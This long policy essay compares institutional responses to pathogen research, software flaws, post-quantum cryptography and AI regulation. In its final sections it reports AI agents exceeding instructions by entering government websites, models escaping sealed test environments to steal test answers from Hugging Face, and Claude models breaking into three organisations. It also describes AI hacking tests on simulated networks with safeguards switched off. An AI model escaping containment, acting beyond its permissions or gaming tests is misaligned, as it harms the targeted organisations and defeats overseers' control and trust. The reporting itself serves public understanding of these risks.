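In his 2022 reply to Critch, Wentworth doubted that governments would restrain AI, because they hadn't banned gain-of-function research despite frightening demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulating it. Events have since tested this argument. Viruses should have been the easier problem, since everybody knows what a plague looks like, while the worst problems with AI are hard to notice, and nobody makes a fortune by enhancing viruses. Yudkowsky told Critch to try the easier task of banning this research first.

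The argument slightly understated what governments had already done. The United States stopped funding some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017, then allowed them again under case-by-case review. In May 2024 it extended special reviews to more experiments, under rules that Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described as narrower than an earlier proposal. But Wentworth's partial retraction a year later was about AI policy, not viruses.

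On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 rules were due to take effect, Trump signed the executive order that also dealt with DNA screening. It told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. The agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the controversy. Some scientists thought this was a strange place to start, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

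The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but it took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal money for experiments that could produce any of seven outcomes and do serious harm to society. They include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's molecules. Animals and plants might have no defence against them. An independent body is to review borderline projects.

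The policy has large exceptions. It doesn't prohibit privately funded research, and says that doing so would require a new law. It also mostly doesn't restrict research done purely on computers, including the design of new biological agents. The policy was not yet fully in place in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency had written detailed rules. Agencies had until mid-November to publish such rules, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their review committees. If everyone meets these deadlines, the full system will exist about twenty months after the order, although the pause on existing projects began within weeks.

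Many scientists dislike the resulting policy. The American Society for Microbiology objected that stopping such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for years, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Its vague wording could stop useful work on vaccines or let a determined researcher describe a dangerous experiment as a safe one.

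Wentworth was right that the world hadn't banned this research, and it still hasn't. In *Caring, the problem within*, Wain-Hobson counts 13 years of argument before the American order and notes that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia hadn't followed it. But the American government did stop paying for the research, against the wishes of many of the experts who do it, which is more than Wentworth's argument led people to expect. Demonstrations don't seem to have caused the change. It came after a pandemic that many Americans blamed on a laboratory, and after an election brought in officials who shared that suspicion. This looks much like the reaction of 2020, which was also strong, late and badly aimed.

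One of Wentworth's readers suggested that the comparison might underrate governments' willingness to act on AI. An enhanced virus threatens people much more than it threatens states, while an AI that could overthrow a government would make officials fear for themselves. That may well make governments more willing to act, but they would need a different tool. The American policy could stop projects quickly because virologists depend on federal grants. Federal money is a tiny share of AI spending, so withdrawing it would stop very little. A government would have to pass a law or control the supply of chips, and it would be acting against companies with far more money and influence than a tuberculosis laboratory.

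## What the response to cyber threats shows

Software security shows more directly than disease control how institutions would use aligned AI, because AI already does part of the work. It finds flaws that people have missed for years and often writes the fix, but companies, volunteers and public bodies still have to check and install the fix. Since break-ins cost firms money, Yudkowsky's theory predicts that they will do better at software security than at installing air filters or screening DNA orders, so a poor record on software would be a bad sign for those other defenses.

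### Two attacks that came after the repair

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later, WannaCry, a program that spread between computers through this flaw and locked people's files for ransom, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. According to the *Washington Post*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used the flaw for spying for more than five years, and Microsoft learned of it only after somebody stole the agency's tools.

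In England, the attack disrupted at least 81 of 236 hospital trusts and led hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that every infected health organisation was running Windows without the repair, or a version too old to be supported. The health service's computing body had sent out warnings in March and April. Some of the machines were scanners that only their manufacturers could update. The attack ended quickly because a researcher happened to trigger an off switch in the program. Six weeks later, companies had had 105 days to install the repair and had seen the first attack spread worldwide. Even so, another attack, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.

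Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that thousands of products use to keep records of their activity. The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a first fix about two weeks after they learned of the flaw, but needed several more versions to get it right. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies less than a week to deal with their exposed systems. Many organisations didn't know whether they had Log4j, because it came inside products they had bought. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on the problem.

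The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American panel that investigated major incidents, reported in 2022 that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the software flaw Log4Shell. A fast and expensive response may have helped prevent one. The board also expected vulnerable copies of the software to remain in use for a decade or longer.

### How quickly organisations install repairs

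CISA keeps a public list of security flaws that attackers have already used. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches measured how quickly organisations fixed these flaws once a patch was available. After 30 days, 85 percent of the flaws were still unpatched. That share fell to half after 55 days and 8 percent after a year. Large-scale attacks typically began about five days after a flaw became public.

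Verizon's figures look more like the exposure model's version with a slow group than its version with steady halving. The open share changes little in the first month. It then halves in about a month, but by the second half of the year a halving takes more than four months. Attackers favour the gateways and firewalls that connect an organisation to the internet. According to Verizon's 2025 report, organisations fully repaired only about 54 percent of the listed flaws in these devices during the year, with a median time of 32 days.

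In 2024 the security-ratings firm Bitsight found a much longer median time to fix flaws on CISA's list, about 174 days. Verizon's data came mostly from organisations that pay to have their systems scanned, while Bitsight examined more than a million organisations from the outside. Flaws not on the list took 621 days, so organisations do respond to evidence of real attacks. Technology companies were the fastest. CISA can order federal agencies to meet a deadline, and they met it considerably more often than organisations that were free to ignore it.

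The slowest organisations tend to be held back by old equipment, few technical staff, or machines that they can't easily stop, rather than by not knowing what to do. A factory that shuts down for maintenance once a year may have to wait eleven months to install a repair released a month after the shutdown. Money is another reason for delay. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre complained in *Cyber chief* (2026) that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover old weaknesses.

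### AI that finds and repairs flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, it planted 63 flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of them (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semi-final a year earlier, the competing systems had found 37 percent of the flaws and repaired 25 percent. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted, and wrote repairs for 11 of them.

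The systems repaired four out of every five planted flaws they found, so repair proved almost as easy to automate as discovery. But the repairs only had to pass DARPA's tests. No one had to persuade volunteers to accept them or get hospitals to install them.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at both finding software flaws and exploiting them. Instead, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Leaving aside whether Mythos is fully aligned, this situation is very close to the deployment problem.

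*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend at exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations published 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so some of the increase may have come from people searching harder. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, saw no sign that Mythos found more than earlier tools had.

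If Epoch AI is right, cheaper models could have found many of these flaws before April, but hardly anybody had paid for the search. That supports the pessimist's view that institutions leave good remedies unused. It also suggests that a developer can get a lot of protection just by paying for work that was already possible. Mythos did raise fewer false alarms, which is valuable when the people who check them are already overworked.

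### From finding a flaw to installing its repair

The two parts of Project Glasswing have gone very differently. In one, partners search their own software, and by late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In the other, Anthropic searches open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the number of possible open-source flaws found by May. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) recorded the number of flaws that the company had reported and the number that maintainers had repaired. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updates every few months.

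| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Repairs installed by most users | Unknown | Unknown |

Maintainers repaired about 530 flaws in those five months but received about 3,500 new reports, so the backlog of reports grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At roughly 100 repairs a month, clearing it would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more.

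The table's rows are not successive stages of one process. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without that review, and some may be false alarms. Some confirmed flaws are duplicates or too minor for anyone to repair. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates from its November totals, so maintainers had received more reports than the table shows.

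Repairs are often quick. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, yet some asked the company to send reports more slowly. They were already receiving many poor AI-written reports from other people, which took time to reject. By November, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of Anthropic's reports, nearly six times the number of flaws they had repaired.

Companies that own their code have done much better. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Firefox normally updates itself, so the repairs probably reached most users soon afterwards. Business customers used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteers. Companies also have staff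 whose job is to repair flaws, and they suffer if flaws are left unrepaired.

Critics doubt some of the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its more detailed public ledger after almost five months. The dashboard showed 421 repairs, but the ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious, while the maintainers called 51.3 percent serious. Maintainers had repaired 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check these comparisons. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also found the data suspicious and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

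If many of the "serious" flaws are minor, the low share of repairs is less alarming, because maintainers can sensibly leave minor flaws until later. But the AI would then also be using up maintainers' scarce time on problems that could have waited. Sorting flaws more accurately by severity might protect more people than finding them faster.

No one has published a count of installed repairs, the number that matters most. Anthropic warns that a repair it counts may not have reached many users. If users installed repairs as slowly as those in Verizon's 2024 data, half of the affected systems would still be exposed almost two months after each repair came out.

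### Who was left out

Power, water, healthcare and communications companies were poorly represented among the first 50 partners. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them from these industries. Most partners maintain code that more than 100 million people depend on, so it was sensible to choose them first, because a fix to that code can protect everyone who installs it. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. If the number is 200,000, the first 200 partners are 0.1% of the total. A small waterworks can't fix the code in software it buys, so it may get little from Mythos anyway.

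Some governments also had to wait for access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was to be the first EU body to get it, nearly two months after the launch, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, which helps American banks, power companies and water utilities defend themselves, had no access in April. The NSA did have access, even though the Pentagon, which oversees it, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

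It isn't clear why CISA lacked access, but the agency had been shrinking since early 2025. By April 2026 it had lost more than a third of its staff, and President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. Its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The administration had also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, so no comparable panel was in place to investigate another flaw like Log4Shell. In September 2025 CISA stopped funding a centre that gave state and local governments free warnings and advice, and the centre began charging for membership. Earlier that year, CISA extended the contract for the worldwide catalogue that gives each software flaw a number only hours before it was due to expire.

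Axios reports that the administration wanted the White House to have more influence over cyber policy, and states and localities to run some of the programmes. A large state might run them well, but a town whose waterworks has no engineer probably wouldn't, and it has now lost some of the free help it used to get. The NSA is no substitute for CISA, because part of its job is to break into foreign computers, so it may prefer to keep a flaw secret, as it did before WannaCry. The government has given civilian agencies lower priority, as it has in its spending on AI.

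### AI against a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how far AI models can get in attacks on simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over "The Last Ones", a network that represents a small and weakly defended firm. AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, and did not deliberately leave any way in.

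On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

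The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons.
- Its software lacked the most recent repairs, from September 2026 onwards.
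- A mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The simulated firm was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems. It's hard to tell whether this made the attack easier or harder, because cloud services can add protection while old systems usually give attackers more weaknesses to exploit. The result means that careful set-up may no longer be enough unless somebody is also ready to respond, but it doesn't show that these models could take over any company for $168.

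AI went from taking over a weak network to taking over a hardened one in less than eight months. In Verizon's data, organisations still hadn't repaired about a fifth of the flaws on CISA's list after six months. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, and *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) argued that AI progress had changed the risks for all of them. Many will need a new budget before they can do much about these risks.

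### Replacing the internet's cryptography

The switch to post-quantum cryptography is one of the best examples of institutions preparing early. Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to calculate, could solve the most widely used of these problems. Nobody has yet announced a quantum computer large enough to do this.

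In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose replacements based on different mathematics. Researchers around the world spent years trying to break the proposals, and broke some of them. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. The American government aimed to move its own systems to the new standards by 2035, at an estimated cost of $7.1 billion. Britain set deadlines of 2031 for its most important systems and 2035 for the rest.

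The change went quickly where a few companies could make it for everyone. Browser makers turned on post-quantum encryption by default, and by late 2025 it protected more than half of the human web traffic that passed through Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the web. But the change had hardly begun for digital signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine, or for many older systems inside companies and governments.

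By mid-2026, AI had become a serious tool for testing cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems yet. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to gain this ability, because the world was already choosing and testing replacements for existing cryptography.

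On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of America's national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately (Inquisitr, *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses*, 2026). Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice the same day (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI explained part of the reason. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote in the joint statement that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had told the American government first, and they moved their own deadlines up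 from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

An optimist can point out that the replacements were ready. If AI had exposed the same weaknesses in 2016, no standards would have been finished, and selecting them took another eight years. Governments and cryptographers had prepared for quantum computers, but their work also protects against the danger from AI. The announcement was also orderly. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that two competing companies warned the government, agreed on what to publish, and restricted access to the research.

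A pessimist can reply that much of the world had not finished switching 32 years after the warning and more than two years after the standards came out. Even the two AI companies, which knew better than almost anyone how fast AI was improving at mathematics, had planned to take several more years. If, purely for illustration, half of the remaining systems switched every three years, about 58 percent would still rely on the old methods in December 2026, 28 months after the standards came out. A late switch also can't protect messages that a spy has already copied, because the spy can decode them whenever a method becomes available.

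Outsiders also have to act without knowing much about the danger. The companies named no affected method, so the manager of a pension system can't tell how urgent the work is. Used-car buyers have a similar problem, because the seller knows more than they do. But here the companies have shown that they mean what they say by hurrying their own switch by several years, which requires pulling engineers off other work. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the statement as strong evidence that no sudden collapse is coming, though the companies still advised everyone to move faster.

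The pessimist has the better case that institutions would not finish in time if they had only a year or two. The preparation that made this switch possible began long before anyone needed it, and a developer with an aligned AI can't start eight years earlier. Its AI could propose and test new standards much faster, but old payment terminals and government databases would still need replacing one by one. Anthropic notes that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, so the time available depends on when somebody less careful finds the same weaknesses, which the companies can't know.

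### Where the work piles up

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), called this period the "defenders' window". Many of these companies sell protection against such attacks, so they stood to gain from alarm.

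The warning was still reasonable. By September, software makers had been publishing fixes at record rates for months, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, the NCSC had observed a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but it found that the attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Their tools, which often ran on cheap open models, gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but let them work faster and at lower cost against organisations that had neglected basic precautions. A better tool for finding software flaws would have done little to help those organisations.

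Finding flaws is therefore no longer the main bottleneck. For open-source software, work now piles up where people have to check and repair the flaws AI finds. AI can also write repairs, so it could shorten that backlog if maintainers come to trust it or get paid help. But repairs protect the public only once they are installed, and installation is the stage that takes longest and that developers control least.

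Speeding up repairs without speeding up their installation can make things worse for a while. Attackers learn from a published repair that the old version has a flaw, and AI helps them exploit it before everyone has updated. The AI agents described by Ezra and Zhang broke into hundreds of organisations this way within days. Keeping the flaw secret is not much safer if attackers will soon have AI that can find it.

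David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, doubts that AI will help defenders as much as attackers in the near future. He builds on security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker can let an AI try a thousand things and doesn't care if 990 of them crash the target. A hospital that let its own AI make changes that freely might shut down an operating theatre. Defenders also have new reasons for caution. Martin notes that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems outside their tests during security evaluations.

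Some of the political problems have known solutions. Browser users accept automatic updates, and federal agencies repair flaws sooner when CISA sets a deadline. A government could extend both practices by requiring sellers to support their products for longer and paying poor organisations to replace products that nobody can repair. An aligned AI could test each update on a copy of the waterworks' system so that the engineer has less reason to fear installing it, though the town would still have to employ an engineer.

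## What governments and AI companies have done about AI since 2023

Most government action on AI since 2023 has targeted the companies that build it rather than the hospitals and waterworks that a dangerous AI might attack. Requiring developers to publish their safety plans may still help by slowing a careless project or warning everyone else, but it doesn't fix weaknesses in the systems an AI might attack. For the deployment problem, it matters how long a warning takes to become a legal duty, whether the duty lasts, and whether it makes anything harder to attack or only restrains or informs developers.

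A reasonable starting point is 30 May 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People had given such warnings for years, but ministers could no longer dismiss them by saying that the industry itself was unworried.

### Summits and testing institutes

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration accepting that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories took on no legal duties, but the summit led to the International AI Safety Report and to government institutes that test AI models, and both have lasted.

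Safety took up less of each later summit. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to write safety frameworks. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was called an "action summit", and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. India's summit in February 2026 was mostly about spreading AI's benefits, and Switzerland is due to hold the next one in 2027. In *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complains that opportunity was driving political decisions by 2025 and 2026, although real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. He partly blames sensational warnings, which he thinks made a backlash inevitable.

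Britain's AISI, which ran the hacking tests described earlier, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million, and its budget has since been about £66 million a year. It tests advanced models and funds safety research, but it isn't a regulator. Companies give it access to their models by agreement, often before release. It has continued under a new government. Its published findings are useful to defenders as well as ministers.

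The American institute has had less money and less stability. Congress gave it up to $10 million in 2024, and it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* describes it as the government's main point of contact with the AI industry for voluntary testing and joint research. CAISI signed the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. They let officials examine models before release but not block them, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

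A month later CAISI lost influence to the security agencies. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement, reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. By July the White House was reportedly planning to give CAISI a central role again, alongside the NSA. An institute can survive such reversals, but they will make it harder to keep good staff.

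### What presidents have done quickly

In July 2023, seven companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House. The commitments were non-binding, as Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted, and covered only models more capable than any then available. On 30 October, Biden issued an executive order that mainly required companies to disclose large training runs, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*. The threshold was 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used at the time. Companies also had to share the results of their safety tests.

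That duty took effect in January 2024, eight months after the statement on extinction. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had relied on existing emergency powers instead of a new law, so Trump could end the duty with a signature.

For the next year the Trump administration mostly opposed restrictions on AI developers. It changed course after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but Trump refused to sign a first version of a new order on 21 May. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. He signed another version on 2 June.

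The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. Developers are not required to do so, and nothing in that part of the document authorises compulsory licensing, as the text itself states.

The rest of the order comes closer to a national hardening programme than anything else in this section. It gave agencies 30 days to do several things:

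- CISA had to issue directives on defending civilian government systems, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.
- The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, to check the flaws that AI finds, decide which matter most and distribute the repairs.
- The White House budget office had to find out whether existing grants could pay for AI that detects flaws.

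A clearinghouse could relieve volunteer maintainers of some work. But the order provides no new money, relies heavily on a shrunken CISA, and does not require any seller or utility to install fixes.

On 12 June, ten days after signing this voluntary order, the administration required Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 from all foreign nationals, reportedly because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had released Fable, which had about the same abilities as Mythos Preview, on 9 June. It couldn't tell which customers were foreign, so it withdrew Fable from everyone. The requirement may also have interrupted some defensive work, because it covered Mythos 5, a version that trusted organisations were using without those safeguards.

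Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic built a better filter. According to the law firm Steptoe, the other terms required Anthropic to search for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the original order "simply cartoonish" and couldn't tell whether it came from hostility to Anthropic or from extreme caution about security.

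OpenAI had a milder experience. At the government's request, it first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, then released it widely about two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the company made "many changes" after talking to officials.

These decisions show that the American government can stop a product within days, which many people had thought politically impossible. But officials were improvising, and both companies asked for a regular procedure. The White House finished one in early August but wouldn't disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) adds that only companies that might choose to take part would learn the details. Secrecy may stop attackers from studying the tests, but it also prevents a hospital buying an AI from knowing what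 the government checked.

### Laws that took longer

Legislatures have been slower than presidents, but most of what they passed is still standing. The table counts from the statement of May 2023.

| Duty on developers | Applies from | Months after the statement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on reporting large training runs | January 2024 | 8 | Repealed in January 2025 |
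| EU rules for the most capable models | August 2025 | 26 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 31 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 43 | Signed but not yet in force |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | December 2027 | 54 | Postponed from August 2026 |

Apart from the order that Trump repealed, each of these took longer than two years, the most that Yudkowsky allows for rivals to catch up. The European Union had a head start, because the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021.

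The Act's most relevant rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Protecting models from theft is a form of hardening. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue.

Europe's postponement applies to a different part of the Act, which covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. Negotiators agreed to the delay in May 2026. The official reason, given in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, is that the technical standards companies need weren't ready. Cooley, a law firm, dates the change to 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The postponed rules include those for AI that helps run water and electricity supplies, so waterworks that buy such systems will lack the Act's intended protection for at least another 16 months.

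The package also strengthens the Act by banning AI made for creating fake nude images and giving the Commission's AI Office more power to enforce the Act, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A deadline that comes before the standards can do harm too, because companies then spend money guessing what the law requires.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stronger bill mentioned earlier. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though bad publicity might be more of a deterrent. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Both laws mainly require disclosure to the public and the state. They don't give officials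 the power to stop a dangerous model, and they provide no money for protection against one.

### Attempts to override the states

Opponents of these state laws have tried to override them through the federal government. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year plan to discourage states from regulating AI. That December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

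More recent proposals would pair limits on state AI laws with federal oversight of AI companies. A draft bill from two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits of the leading developers and override state laws on AI development, but not those on how people use AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that goes further, giving AI companies a legal duty of care and the federal government the power to stop releases. It would also override state laws.

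One strong national law could be better than fifty weak state laws, and companies can't easily follow fifty different sets of rules. But states would give up existing laws for a federal law that may never get the money or staff to work. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to set binding minimum standards and let states go beyond them. By early December Congress had passed neither a bill to replace state laws nor one to set minimum standards, so California's and New York's laws still stood.

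### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit nine months later, and four more later joined them. Each framework was to define the level of risk that the company would consider intolerable. The company would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 companies in 2025. xAI produced a draft in time for Paris but didn't finish it until August 2025, a month after it released its most capable model.

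The three leading developers have since revised their frameworks in different directions. Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025 by adding the risks that an AI might manipulate people or resist shutdown. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones.

Anthropic had made the strictest promise. In 2023 it promised not to train a more capable model until it had adequate protections. It dropped this promise in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called the change the removal of a core safety commitment. Anthropic now promises regular reports on risk, and a delay only under narrower conditions. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In June it said that the world should be able to slow or pause AI development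 together, but that Anthropic would not pause on its own.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written policies that make their caution depend on what their competitors do. This is the bad equilibrium that Yudkowsky described. The companies are being honest about the pressure they face, but as a result their safety frameworks are weakest when a rival is careless, which is when the world would most need them.

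AI companies have delayed or restricted some of their models. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. That summer, OpenAI delayed an openly available model by a few weeks to test it further. In 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that on 28 September the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent at finishing its tasks, and OpenAI wasn't satisfied that it could prevent the model's unauthorised behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing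 new model over safety concerns* describes this as a decision not to release the model at all.

OpenAI acted without a treaty or a promise from any rival to do the same, which counts against the view that competition always prevents restraint. But it was also under heavy public pressure, since the White House had summoned AI executives for the next day. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November. In the exposure model, two extra months would halve the exposed share if its half-life (h) is two months, and cut it by about a fifth if h is six months. Defenders would gain this much only if no rival caught up in the meantime.

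### The alarm of autumn 2026

OpenAI's pause came at the end of a summer of alarming AI security incidents. On 16 July Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, announced that an AI acting by itself had attacked its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking skills in an isolated environment when they broke out, got onto the internet and stole the answers to a test from Hugging Face. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that several days passed before OpenAI noticed they had escaped. Anthropic then checked its records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations from test environments that were supposed to be sealed.

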